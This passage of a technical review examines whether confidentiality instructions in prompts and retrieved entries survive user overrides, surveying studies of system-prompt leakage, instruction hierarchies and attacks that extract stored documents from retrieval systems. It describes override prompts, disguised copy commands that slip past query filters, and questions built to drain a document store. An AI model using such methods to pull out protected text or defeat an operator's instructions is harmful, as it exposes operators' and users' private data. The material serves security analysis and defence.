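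Persistence doesn't always work. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had an AI agent try to extract a secret code from 363 models. After the weaker models had revealed the code, the agent and the researcher directing it held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the 50 or so models that remained. Only one of these conversations succeeded, whereas even a 1% chance of success in each would have produced about 27. A model's resistance was fairly stable in this audit, so an operator whose model had resisted a user's first few overrides could have some confidence that it would resist the next ones.

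### One model, one attack and a simulated leak

Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023 and was small even for that year. A newer model might follow the confidentiality instruction more reliably, but it might also be better at following the user's instruction to ignore it. Adding a command barely changed GPT-4o's results, which suggests that it would have lost less than Llama at 0% exposure, but the two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is only a hint.

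There seems to be no published replication of the exposure experiment on a newer model. The closest recent work, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), tests other methods: four unlearning methods that change the model's parameters, applied to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it was trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors. On standard measures, several made the model behave very much like one that had never read about the authors it was supposed to forget. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model write hostile prompts and rewrite those that failed.

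Hostile prompts led to responses that revealed hidden information between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. Asking the questions in other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, so the high leak rates required hostile prompts. The exact rates are uncertain, because a response counted as a leak if it revealed a fairly small part of the answer, and people who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven.

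Gupta and colleagues also included two methods that work through the model's input, including in-context unlearning. They left both out of the hostile tests because both had already failed on ordinary questions as the forget set grew, so their study doesn't show how a newer model would treat a retrieved instruction. But their results make it less likely that the collapse on Llama 2 was peculiar to one scheme, because high scores on ordinary questions poorly predicted performance under attack for methods that work in quite different ways.

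Wang and colleagues tested only one form of adaptive attack, the countermand. A prompt that repeats part of an entry closely resembles that entry, so the retriever probably found it in most of these trials. Most failures were therefore probably cases where the model received the instruction but didn't follow it. An informed user could also try to avoid retrieval by asking about the target without naming it, which defeated two of the retrieval methods that Wang and colleagues examined. A more resourceful user could combine these approaches or change tactics after a refusal, and might do better than the table shows.

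Wang and colleagues simulated partial leaks by summarising the entry, whereas a real leak might consist of a few complete sentences. A summary a fifth as long as the entry may still convey that the system forbids all discussion of Harry Potter and that this rule has priority over others, while a fragment of the same length might contain only a list of J.K. Rowling's books. But a user who obtained just the last two sentences of the entry would have nearly all of what matters for an override. An operator who finds that 40% of an entry has leaked therefore can't predict the effect from the table alone.

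Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that knowledge of the entry helps an attacker. The USR falls at every step for both kinds of target, and the total fall is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The exact percentages apply to one old model. How much an operator should worry about them depends on how likely a user is to learn what an entry contains.

### Can the provider keep the entries secret?

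Wang and colleagues reply that exposure on this scale is unlikely because providers guard their unlearning entries. The reply has some force, since the user cannot browse the store, which may hold thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant to any one user. But whenever somebody asks about a target, the system puts that target's entry in the prompt, and the user reads what the model generates from it.

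The reply also conflicts with an old rule of security engineering. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a short secret that the army can easily change, should need protection. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers. Since designs leak, employees leave and products can be taken apart, they assume that an adversary knows how a system works and ask whether it is still secure.

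Under this principle, the 99% result from ordinary questions does not measure the security of an unlearning entry. A fair test has to assume the adversary knows at least the general design, which is public here. A defender of the scheme could argue that the entry's wording is the key, so the result for 0% exposure is the right one to use. Even that result is poor, because one question in six still got an answer.

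The wording of an unlearning entry also makes a weak key, because knowing even part of it is immediately useful. A user who knows 60% of an entry can defeat it about half the time. By comparison, someone who knows half of a 128-bit cryptographic key still has to search through 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, or about 18 quintillion.

A key must also be hard to guess. Wang and colleagues have published the request they use to obtain a constraint from GPT-4o, along with examples of the results. Only the name of the target changes between concepts, and the user knows that name because they are asking about it. A user could send the same request to the same model and get a text with much the same content as the hidden one. Nobody seems to have measured how close such a guess would come. An exact match is unlikely because language models vary their wording. But the experiment used summaries rather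 than exact copies, so a guess with the right gist may give the user much of the benefit of seeing the hidden text.

An operator who learns that an entry has leaked can at least replace it, since generating a new one takes only a request or two to the helper model. This would help against a user who relies on the exact wording, but less against one who knows the gist, because every version has to express the same prohibition. The operator could also abandon the published recipe and write constraints in an unusual way. Users would find these harder to guess, but the override that requires no leaked text would be unaffected.

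Users can also learn about an entry from the model's responses. In the paper's example training sample, the constraint requires secrecy "due to copyright issues", and the example refusal repeats that phrase. If real refusals also echo the instruction, each one reveals part of the entry. A user could also find the limits of a prohibition by asking about the author, then the publisher, then a rival book, and noting which questions the model refuses.

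The main official guidance, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is similar. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, including a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It warns that even if the exact wording stays hidden, attackers "will almost certainly" work out many of the rules by using the application and observing its replies.

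One of OWASP's example scenarios is close to the exposure experiment. An attacker extracts a system prompt that prohibits certain content, then uses its contents to get around the prohibition. OWASP considers the fundamental problem to be that the developer relied on the model for a control that another part of the system should enforce, not that the prompt leaked. OWASP wrote this advice about system prompts, but retrieved entries are also hidden text in the same prompt, and the advice rests on weaknesses of the model that reads both.

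### How often hidden prompts leak

Several groups have measured how often outsiders can recover a hidden prompt. Most of this evidence is about system prompts rather than retrieved entries, but it is directly relevant to whether a provider can expect to hide such text from its users.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of hostile queries they had collected from open security communities, repeating every query ten times. In all, 1,064 of the applications leaked their system prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81% to 93.5%.

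Suspected leaks were difficult to check because these prompts are not public. Where possible, Yang and colleagues asked the developer. Otherwise, they required two researchers to confirm the leak independently and the same content to appear in at least seven of ten repetitions, since a model inventing a prompt would be unlikely to produce the same one each time. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

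About 52% of the leaking applications had a confidentiality instruction in the prompt that told the model not to reveal the prompt itself. This alone does not prove that such instructions are useless, because Yang and colleagues could not read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked, and the true figure is probably higher.

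In 4.7% of the leaking applications, the exposed text included content from the application's knowledge base, such as private documents. Unlearning entries would be stored in this kind of knowledge base. Yang and colleagues were trying to extract system prompts, so the 4.7% figure does not show how often someone who wanted the stored documents would get them. In another 0.8% of the leaking applications, mostly on a single platform, the text included the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker can use such rules to design prompts that bypass them, as the informed users did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

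Other counts are similar. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are assistants that people build on top of ChatGPT. The study found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Serpa and colleagues also list public repositories of prompts that outsiders have recovered from more than 30 commercial products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit. The companies behind these products had good reason to guard their prompts and more resources than most operators of a retrieval system.

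Defences look more effective in laboratory studies. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extraction from five models succeeded much less often when the prompt included a defensive instruction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a defence called AdvGuard on Llama 2 against one known extraction method, with seven sets of prompts. The method recovered the exact prompt in at most 2% of cases.

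Both studies, however, use a strict definition of a leak. The 2025 study counts an extraction as successful only if the recovered text scores at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to the real prompt. The exposure experiment suggests that an adversary can succeed with much less. AdvGuard also did well on a looser measure of similarity in meaning, with average scores between 0.08 and 0.33, which is better evidence that little of the content leaked. Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker knew about the defence and wrote prompts to defeat it.

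The audit by Serpa and colleagues covers the widest range of models. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. The agent had unlimited attempts, and a model counted as captured if it ever produced the exact code. Of the 363 models, 296 did. Another 17 could not be tested, for example because they were no longer available or did not handle text. Without these, the share of models captured was 86%.

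The captured models include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek chat model like the one that wrote the answers in the RAGFlow test. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect forgetting on both GPT-4o models. A single capture is strong evidence that these models cannot guarantee the secrecy of anything in their prompts, but weak evidence of how often a model would leak in normal use. Serpa and colleagues also caution that models may not give a meaningless code the same protection as sensitive data.

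The newest models did better. The 50 models that never revealed the code include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, as well as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But progress has not been steady, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code even though their predecessor GPT-5 had not. Serpa and colleagues also stress that a model's success shows only that the techniques they tried failed against it.

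A provider with one of these models has more reason than Wang and colleagues had to expect its entries to stay hidden. A system prompt may be difficult to extract from such a model, and a retrieved entry may be too, although the audit did not test retrieval. The user could still guess the entry's content from the published recipe, or send an override without knowing any of it. Such an override defeated the instruction for one question in six on Llama 2, and nobody seems to have published the corresponding figure for a current model.

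## Why can a user's request override the instruction?

An override can succeed even when the retriever finds the right entry and the model receives it, because of how a language model processes its prompt.

The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens. When a reader asks how *The Salt Ledger* ends, the sequence contains the template's wording, the reader's question and the unlearning entry. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability it gives to token number *t* is

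$$p_\theta(y_t \mid i, u, r, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *i* is the template's instruction, *u* is the user's text and *r* is the retrieved entry. All three go into the same calculation. The entry makes an opening such as "Sorry" more probable, and a command to disregard the entry makes it less probable. The reply depends on which effect is larger. No separate component checks whether the reply respects the prohibition.

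The size of each effect depends on what the model learned in training. The constraint that Wang and colleagues wrote for Harry Potter includes a statement that it has the highest priority, but a user can put the same statement in an override, and the model processes both as text. The labels in their template are also ordinary words that a user could type. This helps to explain why the instruction gradually weakened in the exposure results as the user learned more of it, whereas an enforced rule would have held however much the user knew.

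### Why databases have a cure

Database software once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites use a language called SQL to request records from a database. Suppose a shop's website builds each request by pasting the customer's name into a line of SQL. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the request does, perhaps making the database return every customer's records.

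Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as data, so the customer cannot alter the command.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into using powers the user lacks. Here, the model can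 produce the novel's ending, and the user persuades it to do so.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the problem in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They placed a short command sometimes among a model's instructions and sometimes in the text it had to process. A model that separates the two well would carry out the command only when it was among the instructions. None of the models they tested did this well. Special prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

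Better separation of instructions from data would not fix the unlearning scheme, however. In the NCSC's main example, a job applicant hides a command in a CV, so the attacker's words arrive as data and the recruiter's instruction is the legitimate command. In the unlearning scheme, the user's request is a legitimate command and the provider's prohibition arrives with the retrieved data. A model that never followed instructions found in data would treat the entry as a passage about *The Salt Ledger* and answer the question. Unless the provider gives the entry special authority, the scheme works only because the model does not keep instructions and data apart.

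### Training models to rank instructions

Some developers have tried to teach models which instructions to follow when they conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above retrieved text and tool outputs. They then trained GPT-3.5 on examples of conflict in which the correct response was to behave as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds that were not in its training examples.

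OpenAI publishes the ranking it wants its models to follow in its *Model Spec* (2025), a description of intended behaviour that it revises regularly. The application assigns each message a role, such as developer or user, so users cannot promote their own messages to a higher rank. But the model still has to learn from examples how much weight to give each role. David C describes this kind of training as an attempt to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

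*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank either agreed or conflicted. All the models did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly.

The audit by Serpa and colleagues also in effect tests the hierarchy, because the prohibition was in the system prompt and the hostile requests came from the user. Its capture rate of 86% cannot be compared with the 48%, because the agent could keep trying, whereas the 48% is a rate per conflict. But several of the newest models resisted, so the latest training probably works better than the 2025 results suggest.

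### What rank does a retrieved prohibition have?

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Guidelines come next, and a model may set them aside if the context suggests it. Tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text come last and have "No Authority". A model should ignore commands in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

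A confidentiality instruction that arrives through retrieval could have several ranks under these rules, depending on how the operator sends it.

| How the operator sends the entry | Rank of the prohibition | Result when the user sends an override |
|---|---|---|
| As the output of a search tool | None, unless a higher instruction delegates authority | The user's command prevails |
| As plain text in a user message, with the question | User | Both commands have the same rank |
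| As plain text in a developer message | Developer | The prohibition prevails |

If an operator sends the combined prompt of Wang and colleagues as a user message, the prohibition ranks no higher than the override. It could even lose priority later in the conversation, because OpenAI wants a later message to supersede an earlier one of the same rank. Suppose a reader asks about *The Salt Ledger*, receives a refusal, and then sends an override that does not name the book. The retriever may find nothing, so the only prohibition would be the one in the earlier message, which the override would supersede.

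An operator could reply that the template delegates authority to the entry, since it tells the model to base its response on the retrieved item. That is a reasonable reading if the template is in a developer message. But the same template is used for the staff handbook and every other document in the store. If it delegates authority to all of them, anyone who can slip a document into the store can give the model orders. The operator needs the model to follow commands in some retrieved passages and ignore them in others.

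The model would have trouble telling an unlearning entry from a malicious document, because a malicious document could also describe a topic and end with an order presented as the highest priority. David C mentions techniques from Microsoft that mark parts of a prompt as data so that a model is less likely to follow commands in them. Applying these to everything the retriever returns would probably weaken the unlearning entries too.

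This suggests that models with better protection against planted commands may be worse at keeping secrets under this scheme. That is an inference from how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. There is some evidence against it, since Wang and colleagues report a USR of 99.3% for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI presented in 2024 as its first model with instruction-hierarchy training. However, the questions in that test did not tell the model to disregard the entry, so the two commands did not directly conflict. A direct test would send the same entry as tool output, user text and developer text, follow it with the same override each time, and compare the results.

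In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised edition organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision updates the rules on conflicting instructions, but developers still work within OpenAI's limits and users within those of developers. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. Retrieved text therefore probably still has no authority of its own.

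The new emphasis on intent could help the scheme a little, because a model might honour an entry that arrived through retrieval if it concluded that the operator wrote it. But the model would have to infer this from the text, and the author of a malicious document would also want the model to think the operator wrote it.

### Moving the instruction to the system prompt

The provider could move the prohibition from the store to the system prompt, where it would outrank anything the user writes. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so an operator's system prompt counts as a developer message under the Model Spec.)

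One of OpenAI's examples is close to what the provider wants. A developer sets up a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and tells it to give hints but never the full solution. The pupil orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor offers another hint, which OpenAI considers the correct response.

In another example, a developer sets up a library assistant to print any book on request. The assistant should refuse to print the full text, because OpenAI's rules on creators' rights outrank the developer's instructions, but it may offer a plot summary, with or without spoilers. The operator therefore could not rely on OpenAI's rules to keep the ending of *The Salt Ledger* secret and would depend on its own instruction.

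The move would also help with questions that do not name the target, such as the one about the boy with the scar, because the prohibition would no longer depend on the retriever.

Moving the constraints into the system prompt, however, would make it grow with every complaint, and a user who extracted it would learn all the protected topics at once. For a training sample, the operator could not move the whole entry, because the sample would then appear in every prompt. Moving only the constraint would not be enough, because it refers to "this sample" without identifying it.

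As a compromise, the application could keep the search but put the matching constraint in a developer message. This would keep the prompt short and give the prohibition priority over the user's request, but the retriever could still miss the entry.

None of these arrangements guarantees that a model will follow the ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's highest rules as ones that users and developers cannot override, but this is how a model should behave, and training has to produce that behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

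### Averages and guarantees

A parameterised query protects a database against every possible input. The USR measures something much weaker. Let ℓ(*x*) be the probability that the system's answer to prompt *x* reveals the target, and let *D* be the distribution of questions from which the testers draw their sample. The USR estimates

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)]$$

which depends on the average leak rate over questions of that kind. A guarantee would have the form

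$$\ell(x)\le\varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

with some small ε, and it would cover prompts that no tester had thought of.

Even a perfect test score is compatible with some leaks on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues report a USR of 100% in all five runs on Google's PaLM 2, so the judge found no failure among the 500 questions. If each question independently had a probability *p* of failing, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

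$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. At that upper rate, an assistant that received 10,000 such questions a month would reveal something in about 60 answers.

The bound should probably be higher, because the 500 questions are not independent. There are five on each of 100 topics, and an entry that fails on one question about a topic may well fail on the others. If the five questions on a topic always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100 independent cases, and the same calculation would give a bound of about 3%. The five runs don't help much, since they repeated the same questions.

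For prompts that an adversary chooses, the test gives no useful bound. Suppose ordinary users write a particular prompt *x*\* with probability *w*. The average leak rate *p* must be at least *w* × ℓ(*x*\*), because that prompt alone contributes this much to it. So

$$\ell(x^*)\le \frac{p}{w}$$

If ordinary users write the prompt once in a million questions, and *p* is at most 0.006, the upper limit on ℓ(*x*\*) is 6,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this limit doesn't rule out any value of ℓ(*x*\*). The prompt could work every time and the USR would hardly change. This is how Llama-2-7b-chat could score almost perfectly on ordinary questions and still fail against override prompts.

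More testing can cover more prompts, but not all of them. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>90</sup> different 20-token sequences. The protection a parameterised query provides does not depend on such testing, because it comes from how the database processes its input.

### When the answer cannot depend on the secret

Computer security has a standard definition of a system that reveals nothing about a secret. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 under the name *non-interference*. For a system that answers at random, as language models usually do, it requires that

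$$p(y \mid x, s)=p(y \mid x, s') \quad \text{for all } x, y, s, s'$$

where *s* and *s*′ are any two values the secret could have, *x* is the user's input and *y* is the system's answer. Somebody who changed the secret would make no difference to what any user could see. Users could then learn nothing from the answers, however cleverly they chose their questions.

Take the memo about the Leeds office, and suppose that *s* is the real memo and *s*′ a version in which the office stays open. The operator adds a confidentiality instruction *q*. Non-interference now requires

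$$p_\theta(y \mid x, s, q)=p_\theta(y \mid x, s', q)$$

for every question and answer. The instruction is the same on both sides, but the model still reads a different memo in each case. For the two sides to be equal, the instruction would have to cancel every effect of the memo on every possible answer. The model's calculation contains no step that ensures this, and a single question with different answers is enough to break the condition. The assistant breaks it even when it obeys, because the managers want its answers about rooms in March to take the closure into account.

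The same reasoning applies to a secret in the parameters. Suppose two models have the same unlearning entry and differ only in which version of *The Salt Ledger* they learned from. In one version the heroine drowns, and in the other she sails away. When asked about the ending in the usual way, both models refuse, so a user could not tell them apart. After a successful override, one answers that she drowned and the other that she sailed away, which shows that the entry hid the difference between the models without removing it.

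Exact unlearning would remove the difference, because retraining without the book gives the same distribution of models whichever ending the author wrote. This holds only if the remaining training data doesn't reveal the ending, though book reviews often do.

A system can also satisfy the definition by keeping the secret from the model. If the memo never enters the prompt and the model did not learn its contents in training, the answers cannot depend on it. Other controls work outside the model and restrict where its output can go. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, blocks public posts while private content is in scope.

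Many systems that people reasonably trust also fail to meet non-interference. When a login page rejects a wrong password, its response depends on the secret, and the user learns that one guess was wrong. This hardly matters with a long random password, because an attacker would need an impractical number of guesses. A confidentiality instruction could be similarly safe if the prompts that defeat it were rare enough, and the argument above doesn't rule this out. The 50 models that never revealed their codes to Serpa and colleagues may be in this position. But nobody yet knows how to calculate the number of prompts it would take to get past an instruction, as the designer of a login page can for password guesses.

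## Do such instructions protect text that is already in the prompt?

A user can learn what the Leeds memo contains just by getting the model to repeat or use text in its prompt. Confidentiality instructions reduce these leaks, but how much depends on whether the model can recognise a request as an attempt to get the secret.

### A benchmark for extracting stored documents

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. Earlier results were hard to compare because each study used its own data, models and measures.

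The benchmark uses four collections of documents: about 112,000 medical exchanges, 517,000 emails from the energy company Enron, 26,000 items about Harry Potter and 1,300 about Pokémon. The retrievers are three embedding models of different sizes (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large). The answers come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The attacker asks a series of questions to extract as many of the stored documents as possible. In five of the six attacks, every question has a part that steers the retriever and a command to copy out whatever it finds. In three of these, the steering part is random. One uses a string of random tokens, another a random sentence, and the third text whose embedding resembles that of a random English sentence. The other two adapt to what has already leaked. One optimises each new question so that its embedding lies far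 from everything extracted so far, and the other uses text that might come just before or after a leaked passage.

In the sixth attack, the attacker asks ordinary-looking questions about the subject of the collection, with no command to copy, and follows up on the topics that produce good answers. Of the six attacks, this is the closest to what an employee curious about Leeds might do.

### Separating retrieval from reproduction

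A document can leak only if the retriever finds it and the model then passes on its contents, so Qi and colleagues measure the two steps separately. Let *R<sup>t</sup>* be the documents that the retriever returns for question number *t*, out of *T* questions in all, and let *D*\* be the documents the attacker wants. Retrieval effectiveness is

$$\mathrm{EE}^{R}=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}R^{t}\right)\cap D^{*}\right|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|R^{t}|}$$

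The score is the number of different wanted documents retrieved, divided by the total number of documents returned, including repeats. If ten questions return three documents each, and those 30 results include 12 different wanted documents, the score is 40%.

For reproduction, they compare each answer *A<sup>t</sup>* with the documents behind it:

$$\mathrm{EE}^{G}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi(A^{t},R^{t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|R^{t}|}$$

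They calculate the similarity ψ in two ways. A lexical version measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, and a semantic version compares embeddings, so that it can also detect a paraphrase. A combined score counts the wanted documents that the answers reproduced closely enough for ψ to exceed a threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{EE}=\frac{\left|\{R^{t}_{k}:\psi(A^{t}_{k},R^{t}_{k})>\theta\}\cap D^{*}\right|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|R^{t}|}$$

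If the model copied out six of the 12 documents in the example, this score would be 20%. Qi and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of questions that retrieved at least one wanted document and received an informative answer.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *LeakDojo* that the two steps contribute almost independently to the total leak. Multiplying the share of possible documents that an attack retrieved by the share of questions that triggered copying gave a good estimate of that total. For the most effective attack on GPT-5.1 with the Enron emails, the shares were 85.7% and 99%, which gives an estimate of 84.8%. The measured leak was 83.2%. A defender can therefore prevent bulk copying by bringing either share close to zero, without reducing the other.

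### What the instruction stopped

One of the four defences, which Qi and colleagues call system block, is a confidentiality instruction in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved documents. It reduced copying and the attack success rate when attacks openly asked the model to copy. For the ordinary-looking questions, the success rate and the semantic similarity stayed comparatively high. The results appear in a chart without exact figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

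A command to copy out documents is an obvious request to refuse. But an employee might ask a legitimate question, such as whether Leeds or Manchester would be better for a training day next June. The model can recommend Manchester without quoting the memo, but if the employee asks about enough dates and offices, the pattern of answers will reveal the closure.

The ordinary-looking questions extracted much less text than the others, because they usually produced a paraphrase that blended several documents. In a test on Vietnamese medical records, their lexical score was about 2%, compared with 99% for the embedding-optimised attack. This limits an attacker who wants to steal a whole database. It gives less protection to an operator with one important secret, such as "the Leeds office is closing", because a paraphrase can reveal it completely.

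Qi and colleagues also compared different styles of attack command. Commands that began by telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded least often, apparently because they triggered the model's safety training, and detailed commands with several steps succeeded most often. The countermand in the exposure experiment may therefore have been a fairly weak attack.

### Why a similarity threshold fails against natural questions

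Top-*k* retrieval returns the best matches in the store even when none is good. A similarity threshold discards matches that score below a minimum, and Qi and colleagues judge it the strongest of the four defences. The table shows their figures for retrieval effectiveness, averaged over the four collections. In the last column, the attacker also makes each question differ from the earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold | Threshold, more varied questions |
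|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| Optimised embeddings | 60.9 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Text around leaked passages | 26.5 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Ordinary-looking questions | 24.5 | 31.3 | 36.5 |

A similarity threshold weakens the optimised attack most because that attack is designed to reach unexplored parts of the store. Its questions are strings of tokens that no person would write, and they don't closely resemble any document. On the medical collection, their similarity scores cluster around 0.2, while the natural-language attacks score around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 removes most of the matches for the optimised questions and keeps most of the matches for the natural-language ones.

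Qi and colleagues don't explain why the score for ordinary-looking questions rose from 24.5 to 31.3, but the likely reason is that the threshold reduces the number of documents returned, which is the formula's denominator. If most of the discarded documents were ones the attacker already had, the score can rise even though the attacker obtains fewer different documents in total. For example, 196 different documents out of 800 returns give 24.5%, and 150 out of 480 give 31.3%. The same attack's score fell by about two points in the Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, so the threshold doesn't always raise the score, but it gave little protection in either case.

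A stricter threshold would also stop natural questions. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing. But the system also found far fewer of the documents that legitimate users needed, because a well-disguised attack and a real question have similar scores.

The optimised attack also depends on knowing which embedding model the system uses. In Qi and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails, its retrieval effectiveness was 62% to 91% when the attacker had the right model and 25.5% to 43.5% otherwise. Ordinary-looking questions scored 21% to 45.5% and did no better with a matching model. For a user who knows little about the retriever, ordinary-looking questions may therefore find documents about as well as the optimised attack.

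### Blocking questions and summarising answers

Query blocking uses another language model to judge each question before retrieval and reject those that seem intended to extract documents. It stopped most attacks that contained a command to copy, but had no effect on the ordinary-looking questions, which show no such intent.

Attackers can disguise even an open request to copy the text. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar detector with DeepSeek-V3 and a collection of financial texts, and it reduced the leak from their most effective existing attack from 57.5% to 0.2%. When they rewrote the command so that copying seemed to be part of a harmless task, the leak rose to 59.6%. Adding a filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text only reduced the leak to 26.5%.

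Summarising was the only one of the four defences that reduced reproduction for all six attacks. The system tells the model to summarise the retrieved documents, including only what is necessary to answer the question, and to leave the summary empty if the question is unrelated to the documents. In the Vietnamese test, this reduced the random-token attack's lexical score from 100% to 4.2%, but in the Chinese test it fell only from 61% to 36%. Summaries can still contain the secret, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding a summariser made answers less faithful to the documents.

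Qi and colleagues tried a more thorough approach on the two smaller collections, replacing every stored document with a rewritten version before anyone could query it. This left an average semantic similarity of 53.1, the lowest of any defence that acts on reproduction. Different texts about the same subject also have fairly similar embeddings, so this score does not mean that 53% of the content leaked. Qi and colleagues estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days.

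### Models that follow instructions well also follow the attacker's

When an attack openly asked the models to copy text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of it than the two open models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models being better at following instructions. The comparison alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because the closed models were also larger and the four differed in many other ways. All four are old models, from 2024.

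Zhang and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and also found that models that scored higher on a test of instruction-following tended to leak more often. The correlation was 0.578, so differences in instruction-following statistically account for about a third of the variation in leakage (0.578² ≈ 0.33).

Much of the remaining variation comes from the wording of the attack. On the Enron emails, one attack triggered copying in 84.5% of attempts on GPT-5.1 and 0.2% on DeepSeek-V3, while another succeeded in 4% of attempts on GPT-5.1 and 97.3% on DeepSeek-V3. Testing only one of these attacks would therefore be misleading about which model is safer.

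These tests put no confidentiality instruction in the prompt, so they show how readily models obey an attacker when the prompt doesn't forbid it. A model that follows instructions well may also be better at following the operator's prohibition. There seems to be no published test of document extraction on models released in 2026. In the audit by Serpa and colleagues, several of the newest models never revealed a code in their system prompts. This suggests that the newest models might resist document extraction better, but the audit did not involve retrieval.

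### A direct test of a request to keep secrets

Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyBench*, measured how well such a prohibition works. They used a language model to invent 48 people and about 32,000 of their documents, such as emails, chats and purchase records. Some of the documents contained secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. A RAG assistant then answered messages on behalf of one of these people. Another model played an acquaintance who was not on the list and had up to ten rounds to find out the secret, either by asking directly or steering the conversation towards it.

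The assistant had either a basic system prompt or one that also told it to protect its user's secrets. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant revealed a secret.

| Model | Direct, basic prompt | Direct, instruction | Indirect, basic prompt | Indirect, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
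| Qwen3-30B | 19.3 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6 | 10.1 | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 11.7 |
| Average | 16.3 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 4.8 |

Across both kinds of question, the instruction reduced leaks from 15.8% to 5.1%, a good result for one sentence in a system prompt. It also reduced how often the assistants wrongly withheld secrets from people entitled to know them, from 35.7% to 27.8% of cases, so it did not make them indiscriminately secretive. But results varied widely between models, and Kimi K2 leaked more often under direct questioning when it had the instruction.

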